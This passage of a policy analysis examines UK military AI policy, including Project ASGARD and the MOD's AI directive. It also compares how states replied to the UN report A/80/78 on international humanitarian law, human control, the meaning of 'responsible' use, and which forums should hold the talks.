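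The Army's part of the web is Project ASGARD, which uses AI to connect sensors with artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers. Its stated aim is to make the Army "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). A tenfold gain almost certainly means striking many more targets, even if part of it comes from missing less often, and that leaves people less time to check each target.

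RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, raises a similar concern. It recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards. It also warns that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time risk "excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that win wars, as UK Defence Journal reported. However, one senior policymaker in British defence told RUSI's researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That may be true of the policy, but it dates from a time when headquarters had far fewer targets to consider.

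In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that gives the UK access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so that British systems can learn from battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe the UK as the labs' first international partner. This access would greatly help the imagined launcher tool, which could train on real launchers under real camouflage. Under the directive, however, the team must be able to trace the data back to the point of collection, and the senior officer must be satisfied that foreign data meets British policy. That could be hard when the footage was labelled in the middle of a war.

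Cole and Wilkinson want the government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. The directive already requires a good deal of testing, at least formally, so transparency is the bigger gap.

### Whether the cited policies still stand

As far as published documents show, the five principles and the directive still apply. The ministry treated both as current policy in October 2025. The Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook written to fit the directive, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The ministry had promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a new version.

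The strategy is due to be replaced. Defence secretary John Healey and the Ministry of Defence's other leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026). They also announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which will work on merging intelligence, mapping the electromagnetic environment, automating parts of planning, and fielding swarms of uncrewed systems.

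The leaders undertook to "develop MOD's legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", which could mean adding to the five principles or rewriting them. They named neither the principles nor the directive. They also called for a cultural shift "away from scepticism" about AI. They were writing mainly about everyday work, where more enthusiasm may do no harm. But an analyst looking at a marked lorry needs some scepticism, and the directive calls for training that helps users to "calibrate their trust" in a system.

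Healey resigned that summer. Dan Jarvis succeeded him but was soon replaced by Wes Streeting, as Drone Wars UK noted, and Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. By early December 2026 the ministry did not appear to have published the new approach. The policies the UK cited to the UN therefore remain in force, under ministers who did not write them and who inherited a promise to replace the strategy.

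## Where other states agree and disagree with the UK

Most other governments agree with the UK's two firmest points from 2025, that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to military AI and that people remain responsible for what it does. In the replies that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs collected for A/80/78, even governments that agree on little else agreed on this. Russia called it "generally accepted" that existing law, including IHL, applies fully to AI-based weapons. India took the same view of IHL, and China wants military AI to comply with it. South Korea wrote that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and Russia assigned it to the official who gives the system its task and orders its use.

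Iran was the clearest exception. It said it was "premature to assert the full applicability" of international law, humanitarian law and human rights law to AI, and suggested that the legal framework might have to evolve. This may partly be an attempt to escape the rules, but it is consistent with Iran's call for legally binding agreements on military AI, since states need new law if existing law doesn't fully cover a new technology. Russia, by contrast, thinks existing law covers AI fully, so it sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. The UK made much the same argument about LAWS in 2024.

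Several governments mentioned parts of the law that the UK's submission left out. India, France, South Korea, Switzerland, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia referred to precautions to protect civilians. Austria, Norway and Israel referred to legal reviews, and France wants armed forces to repeat these reviews when new components may significantly change what a weapon does. Repeat reviews could therefore cover software updates made after the UK would usually have finished its own reviews.

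Switzerland warned that "overly permissive legal interpretations", such as a broad definition of a lawful target or a high threshold for acceptable civilian deaths, could end up in a system's design or training data. One legal adviser's overly generous reading of the law may affect one strike, but the same reading in an army's targeting software may affect thousands. Two governments can both sincerely promise to obey IHL and still build tools that recommend very different targets.

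### How much human control

The UK wants human involvement to vary with the system, the environment and the use. The Netherlands takes nearly the same position, under the heading "More human control does not ensure more responsible artificial intelligence". It says no single method suits every system, and would decide the degree of control case by case, based on factors such as the operational context and how people and machines interact.

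This flexibility makes sense for air defence, where an operator may have only seconds to react. But it leaves open how carefully a headquarters should check a target that isn't urgent, such as a warehouse.

The Netherlands also uses stronger wording than the UK. It says armed forces must retain "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the UK asks only for "involvement". An officer who approves every suggestion an AI system makes is involved, but may have little control. Switzerland uses the Dutch formula and adds that armed forces must use AI only if they can reasonably foresee its effects. France wants the operator or commander to be able to judge independently whether a result complies with orders and the law. Germany would set boundaries within which an algorithm may operate, and also requires human judgement. South Korea's "appropriate human involvement" is the closest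 to the British wording, although South Korea links it to measures on judgement and control over the use of force.

Norway, Peru and Mexico want meaningful human control. Peru applies the standard to every decision involving the use of force. Norway wants operators to have an interface that lets them spot and correct unintended consequences. It considers meaningful human control more important the closer a system comes to combat, and gives decision-support systems as an example.

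Norway also varies its requirements with how AI is used, but it sets a minimum, at least on paper, and the UK's 2025 text does not. In the imagined case of the tool that flagged a warehouse, Norway would have to show that the officer could recognise a bad suggestion and stop it, while the UK would have to show that the officer's involvement suited the circumstances, which is much easier to argue afterwards.

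Indonesia supports "effective and meaningful human control" but thinks legal, moral and technical questions about the concept remain unanswered. It wants states to agree on what "meaningful" requires in practice, and the UK's term, "appropriate", needs a definition at least as much.

Russia objects to the terms "meaningful human control", "forms and degrees of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and evaluation", so its criticism covers the British and Dutch standards as well as the Norwegian one. Russia says such notions "generally have no legal bearing" and only politicise the discussion.

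Russia was more concrete than the UK about how to control a system. It suggested limiting the types of target a system can attack, and where and how long it can operate, testing it in realistic conditions, and ensuring that people can switch it off. These are good measures, but Russia would leave each state to choose among them and would allow an "upper-level control system" to intervene instead of a human operator. It also counted greater reliability as a form of control, although a weapon can be reliable even if nobody can stop it.

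Egypt doubts that doctrine offers much assurance of human control. It wrote that governments claim to maintain such control, but that some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous for military advantage. The UK could answer this doubt only with evidence of what its officers do in practice, and it has published very little.

### The word "responsible"

The UK says that global stability requires "ambitious, but responsible development of military AI", and uses its five AI Ethical Principles to explain what "responsible" means. South Korea uses the word in a similar sense, which includes compliance with the law, safeguards against malfunction, and staff who can understand and trace what a system produces. Japan wants explicit, well-defined uses for each system, and promotes transparency to build confidence between states.

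Few governments would object to these practices. Russia also recommends training operators and testing systems throughout their life cycle. In A/80/78, it objects to the concept of responsible use, which it says Western countries promote on the basis of criteria "not known to international law". This objection has some merit, because international law uses "responsibility" mainly to mean that a state must answer for its wrongful acts. "Responsible use" means something closer to careful use, and no treaty defines how careful a state has to be.

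Non-Western states also use the word "responsible", which Russia wrongly treats as a Western term. China calls for a "prudent and responsible approach", India says it is committed to responsible use, and Pakistan wants the UN to draw up guidelines on "the responsible military use of AI".

Iran finds "responsible application" too abstract and open to politicised readings, and would replace it with "peaceful application". It accepts that armed forces can benefit peacefully from AI. The new term would work well for clearing mines or delivering medicine, but it is no more exact than "responsible" and is very hard to apply to software that proposes targets. It could be read strictly to rule out such software, or loosely to allow anything that a government calls self-defence, as nearly every government at war does.

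A better reason to be wary of the word "responsible" is that governments also use it to sort countries and other actors. Lithuania warned against excessive restrictions on military AI, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". South Korea wants controls that stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful capabilities. Egypt opposes "discriminatory export controls", and Indonesia fears barriers that would keep developing countries from getting AI at all. If the label came to determine who could buy advanced chips or software, governments with no say in its definition could lose access to them. The UK did not propose this, but it did stress the importance of "positively demonstrating that we are responsible and trustworthy", which applies the word to the country as well as its software.

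Mexico wrote that, while clear legal frameworks are missing, "responsible" should not be read as "tacit endorsement or acceptance" of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. A government that promises to use a weapon responsibly assumes that it may use it. Mexico therefore wants to tie the word to legality and accountability. El Salvador is less concerned about the word. It also ultimately wants binding law, but it would start with responsible behaviour and build legal commitments on that, because the technology is moving faster than the law.

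The summits that popularised the word have had trouble keeping their supporters. By the Netherlands' count, 58 countries, including itself, backed the 2023 Call to Action. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is awkward for the UK, which co-hosted the second summit and cited the series to the UN as progress.

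### New rules and where to discuss them

The UK asked for discussions about "tangible, effective and appropriate measures". Its examples include norms of behaviour, new communication channels, updated military doctrines and confidence-building measures, which help rivals judge each other's intentions. A direct line between commanders, for instance, could let one side explain a drone malfunction before the other fired back. The UK also wants agreed terminology and help for states that lack expertise.

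The most ambitious item on the UK's list is "arms control agreements that reflect the impact of military AI". The UK did not say whether this means adapting existing treaties or writing new ones, and it proposed no particular treaty or new UN body.

| State | New rules | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Practical measures, norms and arms control agreements | Existing processes and UN discussions |
| South Korea | Binding rules would be premature | UN bodies alongside REAIM and other initiatives |
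| France | Guiding principles for applying existing law | A dedicated process, perhaps in the First Committee |
| Singapore | Responsible application, with no call for a treaty | Open to a UN working group |
| Egypt | International rules, with a binding ban on some LAWS | One new track at the UN |
| Pakistan | Guidelines and restraint measures, with a binding ban on some LAWS | Several existing UN bodies |
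| Russia | No new restrictions | The Group of Governmental Experts and the Disarmament Commission |
| Iran | Legally binding agreements | The UN, by consensus |
| China | Guidelines and national laws, with no pursuit of absolute superiority | Inclusive platforms, with a role for the UN |

South Korea thinks it would be premature to create binding rules before states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. This position has some merit, since a treaty full of undefined terms would be hard to enforce. But Russia and Iran reject the term, so states may never reach a shared understanding of it. South Korea would need another test for when to create binding rules.

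France went further than the UK on the choice of forum. It wants a dedicated process that reaches decisions by consensus, and calls the participation of states that develop and use these systems "absolutely essential". Singapore said it would look favourably on an open-ended working group, a type of UN body that every member state can join. It said that small states depend on multilateral institutions and law, and that a working group would let it take part alongside the countries that build most of the technology.

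Egypt wants a "single-track" UN process because it fears that competing initiatives will produce a patchwork of rules. It would also put command and control and target selection ahead of logistics and surveillance, and offensive capabilities ahead of defensive ones. The UK's list of benefits concentrates on the uses that Egypt would leave until later. Egypt's order makes sense if the aim is to deal first with the decisions most likely to kill people, although surveillance is harder to postpone than logistics because it supplies the information for choosing targets.

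Pakistan would instead divide the work among three bodies. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, would address the nuclear risks, and the Disarmament Commission, which all UN members can attend, would write guidelines. The First Committee would receive regular reports on the technology and might later consider a UN register of military AI. This plan uses the expertise of each body, but a small foreign ministry would struggle to follow all three.

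Russia considers the Group of Governmental Experts "the best forum", with the Disarmament Commission taking up issues that other bodies leave out. It opposes additional forums and calls the REAIM summits divisive, partly because they exclude many states. Egypt responds that the group isn't universal either and has no mandate to cover a subject as broad as military AI. The group decides by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. The UK also values the group, but mentions it only in connection with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

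Other states disagree over the UK's decision to set LAWS aside. Mexico wants them to be an integral part of any talks on military AI, and Egypt considers them the most pressing threat in the field. The Netherlands accepts two separate discussions that complement each other. The separate talks on LAWS have been slow. In November 2026 they ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

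China asks all countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. Germany wrote that its armed forces are examining AI partly to "gain superiority in terms of information, decision-making and effectiveness". The UK worries about a rush for advantage, but it did not renounce the advantage either. China's principle would be very difficult to apply, because no government will admit to wanting absolute superiority and China offered no way to measure it. It does, however, address the arms race directly, while Britain's ethical principles could make every individual system safer without slowing the race.

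### What the UN did with the replies

Guterres ended A/80/78 by recommending that states take "concrete steps" towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" during the Assembly session that began in September 2025. He argued that the Assembly had a good record of setting up inclusive talks on new technologies. He also wanted companies and scientists to contribute, because they have much of the expertise.

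The Assembly took a more modest step in resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, deciding to hold "informal exchanges" in Geneva in one three-day meeting. According to UNODA, states were to share their views on the Secretary-General's conclusions, on proposals for norms and on next steps. UNODA would then give the First Committee a written factual summary in the session that opened in autumn 2026. An exchange of views requires no negotiation, so a government could attend without giving up any of its position.

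The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices, with non-governmental organisations also taking part. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), scheduled an overview of A/80/78, which draws on the replies of April 2025, for the opening session to give participants "a shared baseline".

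This format was close to the UK's request for UN discussions "based on the Secretary-General's report and focused on tangible actions". The discussions were based on the report, but their focus on tangible actions is more doubtful, because three days is very little time to cover everything from logistics to nuclear command and also agree on practical measures. Singapore and Egypt got a brief trial of the universal forum they wanted. Russia had not wanted an additional forum, though this one was only temporary.

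The exchanges could still lead to a permanent forum. *Multilateralism at a Crossroad*, an analysis that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy posted in July 2026, describes a chance to bring the scattered discussions together in one new forum. It cites two likely difficulties: many initiatives already exist, and the great powers are reluctant to make norms jointly. The Assembly can create a working group by majority vote, so Russia could not veto one there. But if the main military powers stayed away, the group would not meet the condition that France called essential, and its rules would mostly cover the states with the least military AI.
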